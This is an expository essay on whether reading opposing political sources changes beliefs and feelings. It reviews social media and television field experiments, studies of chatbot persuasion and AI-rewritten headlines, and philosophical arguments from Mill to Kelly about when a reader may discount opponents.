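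These findings conflict with Mercier's account of how people check what they are told. If people weigh a speaker's interests and reliability, a warning that the writing assistant was biased should have made them discount its suggestions, and it did not. Familiarity also shouldn't make a claim more credible to someone who knows it is false. A defender of Mercier could reply that headlines gain only a tenth of a point from repetition, and that giving an opinion on a survey doesn't commit anyone to anything. The first reply is fair, but the second doesn't explain why people who had heard the warning changed their opinions as much as those who had not. Mor Naaman, the senior researcher on the writing study, told Science News that 20,000 people in Pennsylvania could decide an election. To sway one, the effect would have to last until polling day and change choices as firm as a vote for president,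 and neither experiment tested this.

Overrating one's resistance therefore does the most harm where an opinion is new or weak. The landlords' article won't turn the rent reader against rent caps, and if it makes her a little less sure, she may lose nothing by failing to notice. But suppose the tenants' article also calls in passing for a tax on empty flats, which she has never thought about. By the end of the week she may be arguing for the tax, and if a friend asks when she began to support it, she will probably say she always has.

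## What reading the other side does to people's beliefs

The rent reader might try to correct for her leniency towards the tenants' side by reading more from the landlords' side. Researchers have tested this remedy outside the laboratory by getting people to follow, read or watch opposing sources for weeks or months. Reading the other side could change what she knows, what she thinks of rent caps, or how she feels about people who oppose them, without necessarily changing all three. Political scientists call hostility towards the other party affective polarization, and often measure it with a "feeling thermometer", on which people rate each party from 0 (cold) to 100 (warm).

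### Paying people to follow the other side

*Exposure to opposing views on social media can increase political polarization* (Bail, Argyle and colleagues, 2018) reports the best-known experiment. In October 2017, the researchers surveyed 901 Democrats and 751 Republicans who used Twitter at least three times a week. A week later, they offered a random group of them $11 to follow an automated account for a month, without saying what it would post. The account retweeted 24 messages a day from politicians, commentators, media organisations and nonprofit groups on the other side. Weekly quizzes, worth up to $18 more, checked that people were reading.

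Afterwards, the Republicans who had received the offer were 0.12 points more conservative on a seven-point scale than those who had not. The scale averaged ten policy questions, so this equals moving one answer by a little over one step. The Democrats became 0.02 points more liberal, which could easily be chance.

The paper also reports a much larger shift, 0.60 points, for Republicans who answered every quiz question correctly. The larger figure comes mostly from arithmetic, so it is weak evidence that closer reading hardened people's views more. The method assumes that the offer affected only people who complied with it, and roughly divides the 0.12 by the share who complied. Only 53 of the 316 Republicans in the group answered everything correctly, which makes the result large.

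Bail and colleagues could not say why the Republicans' views changed. Most of the messages came from prominent political figures and organisations, whose views tend to be more extreme than those of ordinary voters. The main outcome was policy opinion, so we can't tell from the result whether these Republicans understood Democrats better or liked them less.

### Offering opposing news on Facebook

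In *Social Media, News Consumption, and Polarization*, Levy (2020) ran an experiment closer to ordinary life. In early 2018, he recruited 37,494 American Facebook users and randomly invited some to subscribe to up to four liberal news pages, such as MSNBC and the New York Times, and others to subscribe to up to four conservative ones, such as Fox News and the Wall Street Journal. A third group received no offer. Levy paid nobody to subscribe, and about half of those with an offer accepted at least one page. Facebook's algorithm then determined which posts they saw. About two months later, 17,635 participants answered a second survey.

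People did read the other side when it appeared in front of them. Levy tracked the browsing of a smaller group. Those offered opposing pages visited the outlets' websites about three times in two weeks, compared with 1.7 times for those who got no offer.

Participants' opinions on political issues and figures hardly changed. The effect was 0.005 standard deviations, and Levy found no sign that some people had moved towards the outlets while others moved away.

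Their feelings did change a little. The gap between their feelings towards their own party and the other one was 0.58 degrees smaller than among people offered congenial pages, and an estimated 0.96 degrees smaller for those who subscribed. The same gap in the United States grew by 4 to 11 degrees from 1996 to 2016, depending on which survey respondents one counts. The clearest change was in how hard people found it to see things from each party's point of view. Most of the difference seems to come from the opposing pages rather than from congenial pages making people more hostile, but Levy is less sure of this because more of the third group completed the final survey.

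### Paying Fox News viewers to watch CNN

David Broockman and Joshua Kalla paid Fox News viewers to watch CNN. *When Fox News viewers flip to CNN, their opinions shift too* (Lempinen, 2022) reports that their 763 participants watched an average of 14 hours of Fox News a week. Broockman and Kalla offered a random 40% of them $15 an hour to watch CNN instead in the evenings, and this group watched an average of 5.8 hours of CNN a week for nearly four weeks in September 2020. To be paid, they had to pass quizzes on the programmes. Broockman and Kalla told Picot, in *Priority Theme Spotlight*, that the CNN viewers answered an average of 12.4 of 15 questions correctly.

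That month, CNN concentrated on the pandemic and was sympathetic to voting by mail, while Fox concentrated on racial protests and warned of election fraud. People who switched to CNN learned what it was covering. *Tu crois que c'est vrai ?* (2025), a French work on how people respond to false news, reports that their knowledge of facts that favoured Democrats or embarrassed Republicans rose by 0.07 to 0.21 standard deviations.

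Compared with the unpaid group, the switchers were also less likely to think that Democrats were trying to steal the election with fraudulent postal ballots, and more supportive of voting by mail. Their attitudes towards policing, race and climate change stayed much the same. *Watching Opposing News Causes Learning and Moderates Attitudes*, a summary of the version published in 2025, reports that attitudes moderated on the subjects CNN covered.

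The Fox viewers' feelings about Donald Trump cooled by about 3 points on a 100-point scale, but they did not trust Joe Biden more or like CNN better. The experiment had no effect on how they voted. Two months later, most had gone back to Fox, and the changes in their opinions had faded.

These people also watched less Fox, so the experiment can't separate the effect of hearing the other side from that of hearing less from their own. They also got a one-sided picture from CNN, which gave little coverage to Trump's successes, such as the agreements between Israel and two Arab states, just as Fox gave little to his failures in the pandemic. Broockman and Kalla call this partisan coverage filtering, and it works like the omissions in the two rent articles.

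### Changing the whole feed

In 2020, academics and Meta staff ran experiments on the feeds of Facebook and Instagram users. Meta had no power to block the results, which appeared in 2023. *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing* (Nyhan, Settle and colleagues, 2023) studied 23,377 American users for three months around the presidential election. For a random half, Facebook moved posts from friends, groups and pages with similar politics further down the feed. Such posts made up 36.2% of what that half saw, compared with 53.7% for the other half.

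Eight measures of political attitudes and beliefs, including feelings towards the parties, positions on issues and belief in false claims, showed no detectable change. Nyhan and colleagues could rule out effects larger than about 0.12 standard deviations. People also became more likely to click on or react to a like-minded post when they saw one, and less likely to do so with an opposing post.

This was a weak test of reading the other side, since more of the freed space in the feed went to politically neutral sources than to opposing ones. Posts from opposing sources rose from 20.7% to 27.9% of the feed, or from about 55 to 71 a day. Only about 7% of what a typical Facebook user sees is political. If that share applied here, people saw roughly one extra political post a day from the other side.

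Two related experiments changed the feed in other ways. One, led by Andrew Guess, showed posts in chronological order instead of letting an algorithm choose. Axios' *New research suggests Facebook algorithm doesn't drive polarization* (2023) reports that polarization did not change significantly. People did see more political content and more untrustworthy content, according to IDDP's *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior* (2023). The other experiment removed reshared posts. Reason (2023), quoting the journal Science, reports that this reduced people's political knowledge but not polarization.

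Measuring feelings immediately gave a different result. In *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media*, people said how they felt about each side after reading each tweet. They felt worse about the other side after tweets an algorithm had picked to attract clicks and replies than after tweets in chronological order. Both results could be right if this irritation is brief.

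| Experiment | What people read or learned | Political opinions | Feelings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bail and colleagues, Twitter, one month | 24 opposing messages a day | Republicans 0.12 points more conservative out of 7, Democrats no clear change | Not a main outcome |
| Levy, Facebook, two months | More visits to opposing news sites | No clear change | Gap between parties about 0.6 to 1 degree smaller |
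| Broockman and Kalla, television, four weeks | More facts that CNN covered | Some shifts towards CNN's coverage, gone after two months | Trump about 3 degrees lower, CNN no higher |
| Nyhan and colleagues, Facebook, three months | Fewer like-minded posts, no change in belief in false claims | No detectable change | No detectable change |

### The backfire dispute

Bail and colleagues describe their result as a backfire effect, in which a message against someone's view strengthens that view. The usual explanation is that the reader argues back as she reads, and so ends up with more reasons for her view than she started with.

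In 2010, the political scientists Brendan Nyhan and Jason Reifler popularized the idea that correcting a false belief can strengthen it. They had students read a mock news report about President George W. Bush's warnings on Iraq. One version added that an official inquiry had found no stockpiles of weapons of mass destruction. Conservatives who read this correction were more likely than those who didn't to believe that Iraq had had the weapons.

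Other researchers then looked for the backfire effect and rarely found it. Thomas Wood and Ethan Porter tested corrections on 52 political issues in five experiments with more than 10,000 people, and none of the corrections backfired. Nyhan and Reifler later worked with Wood and Porter to test corrections of claims by Trump. His supporters accepted the corrections but liked him no less, so people can change their beliefs about facts without changing their feelings about a politician. Views also didn't harden in Guess and Coppock's repeat of the 1979 death penalty experiment or in the two studies by Velez and Liu, so biased assimilation doesn't necessarily lead to backfire.

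These later tests used single facts or short arguments, while Bail and colleagues studied a month of partisan messages on Twitter, so the tests don't refute the Twitter result. Levy's experiment and the CNN experiment are more like the Twitter study, and neither found that people moved away from the views they read or watched.

Levy suggests two reasons for the difference. Opposing politicians and campaigners may annoy people more than opposing news outlets do. Payment may also have brought in people who normally avoid such material because it upsets them. But Broockman and Kalla paid people too, and their viewers moved towards CNN, so payment alone can't explain the difference. The kind of source could explain it, or the Twitter result could partly be luck, since it rests on a small shift among 542 Republicans.

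*Radicalization Kinetics under Algorithmic Exposure in a Stochastic Multiplex Model* (2026) presents a mathematical model in which more contact with opposing views can polarize a whole population if those views mostly repel people. The model was not fitted to data, and the paper notes that researchers dispute whether such repulsion happens. The reader in the rent example therefore has little reason to fear that an opposing article will make her more extreme. Judging by most of these experiments, it would change her opinion slightly or not at all.

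### Why people avoid opposing texts

In 2017, Jeremy Frimer, Linda Skitka and Matt Motyl reported that most people on both sides of the same-sex marriage debate gave up a chance to win money so they could avoid hearing from the other side. Participants in their studies expected listening to be frustrating and tiring, and to damage their relationship with the speaker. Already knowing the other side's views did not explain their avoidance.

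People tend to overestimate how unpleasant opposing views will be. Charles Dorison, Julia Minson and Todd Rogers (2019) found in *Selective Exposure Partly Relies on Faulty Affective Forecasts* that Hillary Clinton voters overestimated how much they would dislike watching Trump's inaugural address and reading statements by Trump voters. Democrats and Republicans made the same mistake about speeches by senators from the other party.

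People made this mistake largely because they underestimated how much of the opposing material they would agree with. When the researchers told them about the mistake, they became more willing to choose opposing material. The rent reader may expect the landlords' article to be all greed and complaint, then find herself sympathising with the couple who can't pay for their roof.

*Challenging Partisan Expectations Reduces Political Polarization* (2026) fits this explanation. The experiment compares sources from people's own party and the other party that either agree or disagree with them. When a source from the other party agreed with people, affective polarization fell by 6.7 points among Democrats and 3.7 among Republicans. People also came to see the parties as 9 to 10 points less divided on the issues. When a source from the other party disagreed, as people would expect, affective polarization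 still fell by about 3 points in both parties, but people saw the parties as no less divided. Neither kind of source from the other party clearly reduced polarization in people's own attitudes.

Lira Luttges, Castelo and colleagues (2026) report in *Synthetic Contact with AI Reduces Cross-Partisan Animosity* that simulated conversations with the other side make people less hostile to it. As in Levy's experiment, the finding concerns feelings and doesn't show that anyone judged the other side's arguments better.

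### What suspicion costs

A reader who opens an opposing text may still discount it because of its source. DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026), in *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities*, measured how much this matters when the text is meant to correct a mistake. They recruited 2,144 Americans who held at least one of six beliefs about economics that most academic economists reject, such as the belief that limits on rent increases improve the amount and quality of affordable housing. Each person had a three-round conversation with ChatGPT, which was instructed to argue for the economists' view without making up evidence.

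Before the conversation, a random quarter of participants read that the chatbot's training data leaned towards the other party. Another quarter saw the same warning along with facts about political donations or statements by the head of OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and a photograph of him with a politician from that party. The rest read either nothing or a general caution that AI systems can be biased.

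People who read no warning moved 1.20 points away from the mistaken belief on a scale from 0 to 4. Those who read the stronger warning moved 0.86 points, 28% less (margin of error 16% to 40%), and those who read the milder one moved 0.93 points, 23% less. The stronger warning cut the share who gave up the belief entirely from 34.4% to 22.1%. The general caution made no difference, much like the warnings in the writing assistant experiments. People seem to discount a source more when they think it is on the other side than when they think it might be wrong.

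DiGiuseppe and Robison found little evidence that warned people stopped paying attention or dismissed the arguments, though they had expected that either might happen. People who had read the stronger warning wrote more than the others and argued back more, much as the backfire theory predicts, but on average they still moved towards the economists' view. They were also less willing to let an AI system challenge their opinions again.

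All the groups talked to a chatbot with the same instructions, so the people who were warned resisted arguments that were no worse than the ones other people heard. In signal detection terms, their response threshold shifted toward rejecting arguments. The experiment can't show whether their ability to tell true claims from false ones changed, because no group talked to a chatbot that argued for something false. A warning that makes people 28% harder to correct might also make them harder to mislead, which might help a reader who often meets bad arguments from the other side.

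### Taking out the slanted wording

If slanted words make readers suspicious, removing them might lead readers to judge a text more fairly. Feroz and Kunst (2026) tested this in *Can AI Debias the News?* using ten opinion headlines and their one-sentence summaries from MSNBC, a liberal American network. In the first experiment, a language model only replaced charged words with milder ones, such as "attack" with "criticism" and "license" with "permission".

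The 176 conservatives who read a mixture of original and softened headlines rated the two kinds about the same for bias and trustworthiness, and were no more open to the softened ones. Separate conservative raters, who saw both versions of each headline side by side, rated the softened version as less biased, at 59.4 against 63.1 on a 100-point scale. So people could detect the difference in wording when they compared the two versions, but it made little difference to their ratings when they read one headline at a time.

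In the second experiment, the model could rewrite the whole headline in a style meant to suit conservatives. It changed one headline, "Trump's new attack on the Civil Rights Act is a license to discriminate", to say that critics viewed his order as permitting discrimination. The 176 conservatives trusted the rewritten headlines more, by 0.37 points on a seven-point scale, and saw less bias in them, by 0.34 points. They also found them slightly more complete. Readers overall became 0.19 points more open to considering the writer's perspective. The 172 liberals did not object to the changes and trusted the new versions slightly more, by 0.16 points.

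But the new headlines also claim less than the originals. "Is a license to discriminate" is the writer's own accusation, while "viewed as permitting discrimination" only reports that someone makes it. When another group of conservatives compared the new headlines with the originals, they judged that a factual claim had changed 38% of the time, against 24% for the simple word swaps. Readers may have trusted the new headlines because they contained less to disagree with. A reader in the rent example who prefers the recast version of the landlords' article might be responding to a weaker argument rather than a fairer one.

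### Whether readers noticed the slant

None of the large field experiments asked people to find the slant in what they read or watched. Nyhan and colleagues classified Facebook sources by the likely politics of the people behind them or following them, and note that they did not measure the slant of the posts. A post from an opposing source could have been a loaded attack or had nothing to do with politics. Bail and colleagues, like Broockman and Kalla, quizzed people on the content only to check that they had read or watched it.

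The closest thing to a measure of noticing comes from the Fox viewers. After a month of CNN, they were 0.20 standard deviations more likely to disagree with the statement "If Donald Trump did something bad, Fox News would discuss it". They had seen bad news about Trump that Fox was leaving out, and some seem to have noticed the omission. Likewise, if the landlords' article mentions the drop in building, the rent reader could learn that the tenants' article left it out.

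But agreeing that Fox protects Trump is different from finding an omission in a particular report, and the viewers might have become more critical of Fox because they now liked Trump less. Nobody tested whether they noticed what CNN left out. Their opinion of CNN stayed the same, which might mean that they saw its omissions clearly or had always distrusted it.

A researcher could test whether viewers have become better judges of the other side or have only become used to it. Both groups would get the same mixture of slanted and fair sentences at the end of the month, half from each side. The researcher would score how well they tell slanted sentences from fair ones (discernment) separately from how readily they call any sentence biased (response threshold). Without separate scores, a change in trust is hard to interpret. Suppose a Fox viewer flags fewer of CNN's sentences as biased after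 watching it for a month. She has become a better judge if the sentences she stopped flagging are all fair, but if they include slanted ones as well, she has only become used to CNN.

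## Whether to read writers one believes to be wrong

The experiments suggest that reading the landlords' side would change the rent reader's opinion only a little, so she might wonder whether it is worth her time. She thinks the landlords are wrong, and some of their arguments are certainly bad. Philosophers disagree about whether these are good enough reasons not to read an article.

### The case for hearing opponents out

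John Stuart Mill made the best-known case for reading opponents in *On Liberty* (1859). "He who knows only his own side of the case," he wrote, "knows little of that." He made an exception for mathematics, where a student who has learned a proof doesn't need to meet anyone who denies the theorem. But in politics and morals, he thought, three-quarters of the case for any disputed opinion consists of explaining away whatever seems to favour a rival one. If the rent reader doesn't know why landlords think caps reduce building, she can't know whether anyone has answered them. On Mill's view, she has no ground for preferring either opinion and ought to suspend judgment.

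He also says she must hear the other side's reasons from people who believe them and will argue for them as strongly as they can, because her own teachers would present them along with refutations. A tenants' newsletter listing "five landlord myths" would not be enough.

Mill considers the objection that ordinary people can leave opposing arguments to specialists. He replies that specialists can only answer objections that people are free to state, and that nobody can tell whether an answer is satisfactory unless the objectors can respond. This is a good argument for letting landlords publish, but it doesn't show that the reader in the rent example has to read them herself. His better argument for reading them is that when nobody challenges an opinion, people end up repeating it without understanding it, which is a loss even if the opinion is true.

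He applies this severe standard even to astronomy. He holds that people don't understand the grounds for their belief that the earth goes round the sun until they know why the sun can't be going round the earth.

### Why knowledge seems to license ignoring evidence

In 1972, Saul Kripke gave a lecture in Cambridge containing an argument that seems to justify never listening to an opponent again. Gilbert Harman published a version of it the next year, and philosophers now call it the dogmatism paradox. It works for any claim *p* that a person knows:

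1. I know that *p* is true.
2. Any evidence against a true claim is misleading, because it points towards something false.
3. So I know that any evidence against *p* is misleading.
4. I should disregard evidence that I know is misleading.
5. So I may disregard any evidence against *p* that I meet from now on.

Each step of Kripke's argument looks right, but the conclusion is absurd. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Paradoxes* gives the example of someone who knows his car is in the parking lot. Doug, a reliable colleague, reports seeing a car just like it being towed away. By Kripke's argument, the owner may dismiss Doug's report, then a call from the towing service, and finally the sight of the empty space.

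Harman replied that getting new evidence can change what a person knows. Before Doug speaks, the owner knows where his car is, and so knows that any report to the contrary would be misleading. After Doug speaks, the owner may no longer know where his car is, and then he has no basis for calling the report misleading. Likewise, the rent reader may know today that caps reduce evictions, but if she reads a good study tomorrow that finds otherwise, she may no longer know this, and would then have no right to ignore the study.

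Kripke noticed that this reply does not stop a dogmatist who makes sure, while he still has the knowledge, that he never meets the evidence. Kelly, in *Disagreement, Dogmatism, and Belief Polarization* (2008), retells a story from the philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce about a friend who begged him not to read a certain newspaper. The friend pointed out that Peirce accepted free trade as the true doctrine, wasn't an expert in economics, and might fall for the newspaper's fallacies.

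The advice of Peirce's friend is bad if reading takes no time or effort and the reader judges well. The statistician I. J. Good proved in 1967 that gathering evidence never makes a person's decisions worse on average if it takes no time, effort or money. But his proof assumes that she will weigh the evidence correctly, which is what the friend doubted.

Simpson (2024), in *The Dogmatism Puzzle Undone*, rejects the third step of the paradox. He knows that his wife's birthday is January 28. But if her mother produced a convincing birth certificate for January 26 and explained why she had lied for years, he could not reasonably dismiss it. He can already see this, so although he knows the date, he isn't in a position to know that all evidence against it would be misleading. If Simpson is right, Peirce's friend wasn't entitled to avoid the newspaper, even before he had seen any contrary evidence.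 But Simpson seems to give up a very plausible principle, that people can know whatever they see follows from what they know.

### Refusing to be moved

Jeremy Fantl accepts the dogmatist conclusion for some cases. In *Précis of The Limitations of the Open Mind* (2024), which summarises his 2018 book, he argues that a person sometimes should not be open-minded towards an argument. By his definition, she is open-minded towards it only if she is willing to lose confidence in her own view when, after some time with the argument, every step seems compelling and she can't find the flaw.

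Fantl first claims that a person can know something even if she can't find the flaw in an argument against it. The ancient philosopher Zeno argued that nothing moves, and few people can say where he went wrong, but everyone knows that things move. Fantl then argues that people should act on what they know. Someone who knows that a glass contains petrol shouldn't drink from it, and someone who knows that an argument is misleading shouldn't let it raise her confidence in its conclusion. He means this to apply to some controversial subjects too, including vaccines, global warming and the Kennedy assassination.

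Fantl and Mill disagree about what knowledge requires. Fantl says that laypeople have enough support to know that the earth goes round the sun, although most could not defend the claim against a skilled opponent. He seems right, because people learn most facts from others who have checked them, and it would be odd to say that people have no grounds for believing those facts.

He also thinks an amateur who can't find the flaw in an argument should lose less confidence than an expert who can't, because the amateur can tell herself that the argument was bound to look good to someone who doesn't understand the subject. Ballantyne questions this in *Let Me Think About It More* (2024). He worries that an amateur's sense of what is obvious is unreliable, because she has never seen a representative sample of the evidence.

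None of this means people shouldn't read their opponents. Fantl allows that one can engage with an argument closed-mindedly, to understand the other person or change their mind. But he finds this hard in conversation. If a friend believes in the QAnon conspiracy theory, pretending to be open to persuasion is deceptive, and admitting that one isn't sounds condescending. The philosopher Miriam Schleifer McCormick is more hopeful. In *Comments on Jeremy Fantl's The Limitations of the Open Mind* (2024), she argues that the spread of harmful false beliefs is a good reason to engage with at least some of the people who hold them.

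A reader has it easier, because she deceives nobody by reading the landlords' article with no intention of changing her mind. But she may change it anyway. The students who read about spanking moved most of the way from their original view to being unsure, then misremembered what that view had been.

The obvious objection to Fantl is that people often wrongly think they know. He answers that a rule can be sound even if people misapply it. It is safe to fire an empty gun, for example, even though some people misjudge whether their gun is empty. But a gun owner can open the chamber and look, while a reader has only her feeling of being sure, which is a poor guide on disputed questions. A reader who overrates her knowledge will therefore use Fantl's rule more often than she should. Fantl grants that he says little in his book about how to tell when one knows.

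### Arguments one is in no position to judge

Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist and blogger, has a different reason for ignoring some arguments. In *Epistemic Learned Helplessness* (2013), he describes reading Immanuel Velikovsky's *Ages in Chaos*, a work of pseudohistory, and finding it obviously correct. He then read the rebuttals, which seemed so devastating that he felt stupid for having believed Velikovsky. The replies to the rebuttals convinced him again, and he kept changing his mind for several more rounds.

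He escaped by reading other cranks. Several were almost as persuasive as Velikovsky, but their theories contradicted one another. One traced the story of Noah's Flood to the loss of Atlantis, and another to a shift in the earth's orbit. All of these arguments had convinced him, but most had to be wrong, so he concluded that he was gullible about ancient history and decided to believe the professors.

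Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a belief in the light of evidence, supports this. The odds of a claim after hearing an argument for it are:

new odds = old odds × (chance of a convincing argument if true / chance of a convincing argument if false)

Suppose a skilled writer could make the claim sound convincing to Alexander nine times in ten whether or not it was true. The likelihood ratio would be 0.9/0.9, or 1, so finding the book convincing would leave his odds on the claim unchanged. For a specialist who sees through most false arguments, the ratio might be 0.9/0.1, or 9, so finding the same book convincing would be strong evidence for the claim.

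Alexander recommends this attitude only for notoriously deceptive arguments in fields one knows little about, but he suspects that most people should use it more widely than he does. He also acknowledges that people who lack it, though more likely to become cranks or terrorists, are the only ones who can discover that something everybody accepts is wrong. A law student commenting on the repost gives the example of *Buck v. Bell*, in which the US Supreme Court upheld compulsory sterilisation. The arguments in favour were very good by the legal and scientific standards of the time, so trusting respectable opinion would have misled a reader.

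The rule also has to apply to both sides. If a reader can't tell good studies of rent caps from bad ones, the studies in a tenants' article should persuade her no more than those in a landlords' article.

### Dismissing the writer as biased

Often the reason for not reading something concerns its writer. The rent reader might say that landlords have money at stake, so there's no point in listening to them. Ballantyne (2015), in *Debunking Biased Thinkers (Including Ourselves)*, examines this move and finds four arguments people might use to justify it:

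1. **"I'm right, so they must be biased."** Anyone could use this argument to dismiss any opponent, including one who knows far more.
2. **"They have seen overwhelming evidence and still disagree."** This works against well-informed members of the Flat Earth Society, but few disputes are so one-sided.
3. **"Something in their situation would bias anyone."** At a school music contest, a man says that Aksel played better than Kirsten. He turns out to be Aksel's father.
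4. **"One of us must be biased, and I'm not."**

Research on the bias blind spot undermines the last of these, because people usually feel unbiased whether or not they are. Ballantyne compares this to flying a small plane at high altitude. Lack of oxygen impairs a pilot's reasoning without her noticing, so a pilot who knows this shouldn't trust her fuel calculations just because they seem right, and she needs an oxygen detector. The physiologist J. S. Haldane, who experimented on himself in a low-pressure chamber, reported that he always felt quite sane inside it and only realised afterwards that he could not have been.

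The argument from the other person's situation is better, but people who use it look for things that would bias an opponent and rarely for things that would help the opponent judge well. Aksel's father, for example, might be a professional contest judge who has trained himself to correct for favouritism. The same factor may also apply to the accuser. If the rent reader is a tenant, she has money at stake too.

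Ballantyne thinks it is sometimes fair to explain away opponents, as with Aksel's father and climate researchers paid by the oil industry. In harder cases, he thinks people should be less confident in their controversial opinions, because they can't explain away their opponents as easily as they had assumed.

A writer's bias is a reason to doubt only the claims that rest on the writer's word. If the landlords' association says that a retired couple can't pay for a new roof, its interest is a reason to doubt the story. But if it argues that building fell after an earlier rent cap, the reader can look up the building figures, which are the same whoever cites them.

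### Whether uneven scrutiny can leave a belief justified

The rent reader might read both sides but check the opposing arguments more closely, as people tend to do. In a 2008 paper, Kelly asks whether the beliefs she ends up with can be reasonable. He had in mind the 1979 death penalty experiment, and he took it as established that mixed evidence pushes people's opinions further apart. Later experiments have not confirmed this, but his argument depends only on the uneven scrutiny, which is well supported.

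Kelly uses the example of Cebes, a character in one of Plato's dialogues, who hears Socrates argue that the soul is immortal. In Kelly's version, Cebes is sure that it is not. In one case, he reasons that the conclusion is false, so the argument must contain a flaw, and he stops there. In the other, the same conviction makes him examine the argument until he finds a real ambiguity that he would otherwise have missed. Kelly defends Cebes in the second case. His prior belief made him look, but he rejects the argument because of the flaw, which would be just as much of a flaw if someone who believed in immortality had found it.

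The same thing happens with explanations. Suppose a state with the death penalty has fewer murders than its neighbour. Someone who believes in deterrence takes this as support and looks no further, while someone who doesn't may look for another explanation and find, say, that the neighbour is poorer. She is right to give the figures less weight, because how strongly they support deterrence depends on the other explanations she knows of. Over many such cases, two people with the same figures can come to disagree more and more, even though each responds sensibly to the considerations they know of.

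Kelly does not accept that a well-founded belief entitles its holder to put more trust in studies that agree with it, as the psychologists who ran the 1979 experiment suggested. By that rule, a person's opinion could depend on which study she read first. The earlier calculation, in which half of all studies are sound and the rest are equally likely to report either result, shows how to avoid this. A reader who thinks it 50% likely that caps reduce evictions should move to 75% after reading a study that finds they do. If a second study finds the opposite, she should give it only a one in three chance of being sound. But she should also lower the first study's chance of being sound from one in two to one in three, and her belief about caps then returns to 50%. She would be wrong to discount the second study without also reassessing the first.

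Kelly regards how long to spend on each argument as a practical question. The answer can depend on whether one has a plane to catch, which has no bearing on how strong the evidence is. Scientists spend more effort on results that don't fit their theories, and he doesn't think this is unreasonable. *Virtuous and Vicious Selective Scrutiny* (2021) takes him to be defending selective scrutiny as a rational practice, but he attaches an important condition.

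Kelly imagines someone whose only informant about a man called Leopold passes on everything bad about him and withholds everything good. She can reasonably think badly of Leopold at first, but she should become less confident once she learns what the informant has been doing. Uneven scrutiny filters a person's evidence in much the same way, except that she does the filtering herself. So Kelly thinks that people who know about it should be less confident in the beliefs that have probably benefited from it, especially those they have held for a long time. He exempts anyone with a special reason to think that she responds to evidence differently from most people, but readers with a bias blind spot will be quick to claim this exemption.

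### Eight arguments against five

An invented example illustrates the effect. Each side of the rent debate offers ten arguments, five sound and five flawed. "Sound" here means that an argument gives its conclusion some real support, so both sides can have sound arguments. The rent reader goes through all twenty and catches two of the five flawed arguments on her own side and four of the five on the landlords' side. She also wrongly rejects one of the landlords' sound arguments.

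She accepts eight of the tenants' arguments, three of them flawed, and five of the landlords', one of them flawed. If each argument she accepts doubles the odds in favour of its side, she ends up at eight to one for the cap, or 89% sure. If she had rejected all the flawed arguments and no others, she would have accepted five from each side and been 50% sure.

She would not feel she had been unfair, because she read both sides in full and six of the seven arguments she rejected were flawed. More reading of the same kind would not help. If she sorted another ten arguments from each side in the same way, the count would be 16 to 10, and she would be over 98% sure.

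The landlords' surviving arguments are also sound more often than the tenants', at four of five (80%) compared with five of eight (63%). An opposing argument that she has tried hard to refute and couldn't deserves more weight than a friendly one that she accepted with little scrutiny.

Most of the harm comes from the three flawed arguments she missed on her own side. Reading the landlords' case might not reveal them, because an article against rent caps may never mention the tenants' arguments. She needs to read someone who has checked the tenants' arguments for mistakes, and the people most likely to have done that are those who dislike the conclusion.

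Suppose that a critic on the landlords' side is her mirror image. He catches four of the tenants' five flawed arguments, including the two that she caught, and wrongly objects to one sound one. She could accept all his objections, or she could check them as she checks other opposing arguments, accepting four in five of the good ones and seeing through four in five of the bad ones. On average, this would happen:

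| | Tenants' arguments left | Flawed ones among them | Landlords' arguments left | Confidence in the cap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| She reads both sides alone | 8 | 3 | 5 | 89% |
| She accepts every objection | 5 | 1 | 5 | 50% |
| She checks each objection | 6.2 | 1.4 | 5 | about 70% |

Only three of his five objections concern arguments she still accepts, but those three would correct most of the imbalance. Ten more arguments from each side would make it worse.

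### How far to trust the critics

Critics also reject sound arguments, so the invented critic may be more accurate than a real one. In the syllogism experiment by Keller and colleagues, very conservative participants caught more of the invalid liberal arguments than very liberal participants did, but they also rejected twice as many of the valid ones. They were more suspicious, but no better at telling valid arguments from invalid ones. At those rates, a critic who read five flawed arguments and five sound ones would find about three of the flaws, compared with two for a supporter, and about three in ten of the critic's objections would be mistaken.

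So the reader of the tenants' article learns little from the fact that a landlord rejects an argument for rent caps, but she can use the reason he gives. Participants in that experiment could only call an argument valid or invalid, while a published critic usually says what is wrong, and checking an alleged mistake is often easier than finding one. This is especially true of omissions. A critic could tell her in one sentence that the article leaves out the drop in construction, and she could then look up the figures.

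Heterodox Academy's *All Minus One*, an abridged edition of Mill, recommends engaging with people who have a different confirmation bias and will criticise one's ideas. Its introduction calls this the cure, which is too strong, because the reader will judge their criticism with her own confirmation bias. In the table, she is still too sure, at 70%, after checking the objections.

Nobody has time to hear out the ablest opponents of everything they believe, as Mill's programme requires, but reading one critical review of an article takes only a few minutes. A reader could limit this to opinions that she votes on, spends money on or tries to persuade others of.

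Lack of expertise is more serious. If the critic says that a study chose the wrong comparison cities, the reader may be no better able to judge than Alexander was with Velikovsky, and she could change her mind with every reply. She shouldn't treat the study as refuted, but she can stop counting it as one of her reasons until she learns what housing economists outside the dispute think of it. Losing one reason for the cap doesn't show that the cap is a bad idea, since some arguments for a true conclusion can be poor.

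Reading criticism of her own side also would not show her that she was wrong to reject a sound argument from the landlords. To see that, she would have to read the landlords' reply to the objection that convinced her, written by someone who believes that reply.

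## What makes readers better judges of what they read

People read most articles without a critic's review, so researchers have also tried to train readers to judge for themselves. Many of these trials can't show whether training made people better at telling good material from bad or only more suspicious, because they tested people mainly on bad material.

### Being shown that one was fooled

In 2002 Brad Sagarin, Robert Cialdini and two other psychologists published *Dispelling the Illusion of Invulnerability*, three studies of advertisements that use false authority. They taught students to tell a legitimate authority, with real expertise in the matter, from an illegitimate one, such as a model posing as a stockbroker. In the first study, the lesson made advertisements with illegitimate authorities less persuasive and those with legitimate ones more persuasive. General suspicion would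 have made both less persuasive. In the second study, the effect carried over to advertisements the students had not seen before, lasted beyond the session and appeared outside the laboratory.

In Study 3, the researchers compared two ways of showing students that deceptive advertisements could fool them. They told one group that such advertisements fool people, including students like them. The other group looked at an advertisement with a fake stockbroker and wrote down how convincing they found it. The researchers then had them look back at their answers and pointed out that anyone who had found it even somewhat convincing had been fooled, and had probably not noticed that the stockbroker was a fake. This second group resisted deceptive advertisements most, while telling students that they were vulnerable had a weaker effect.

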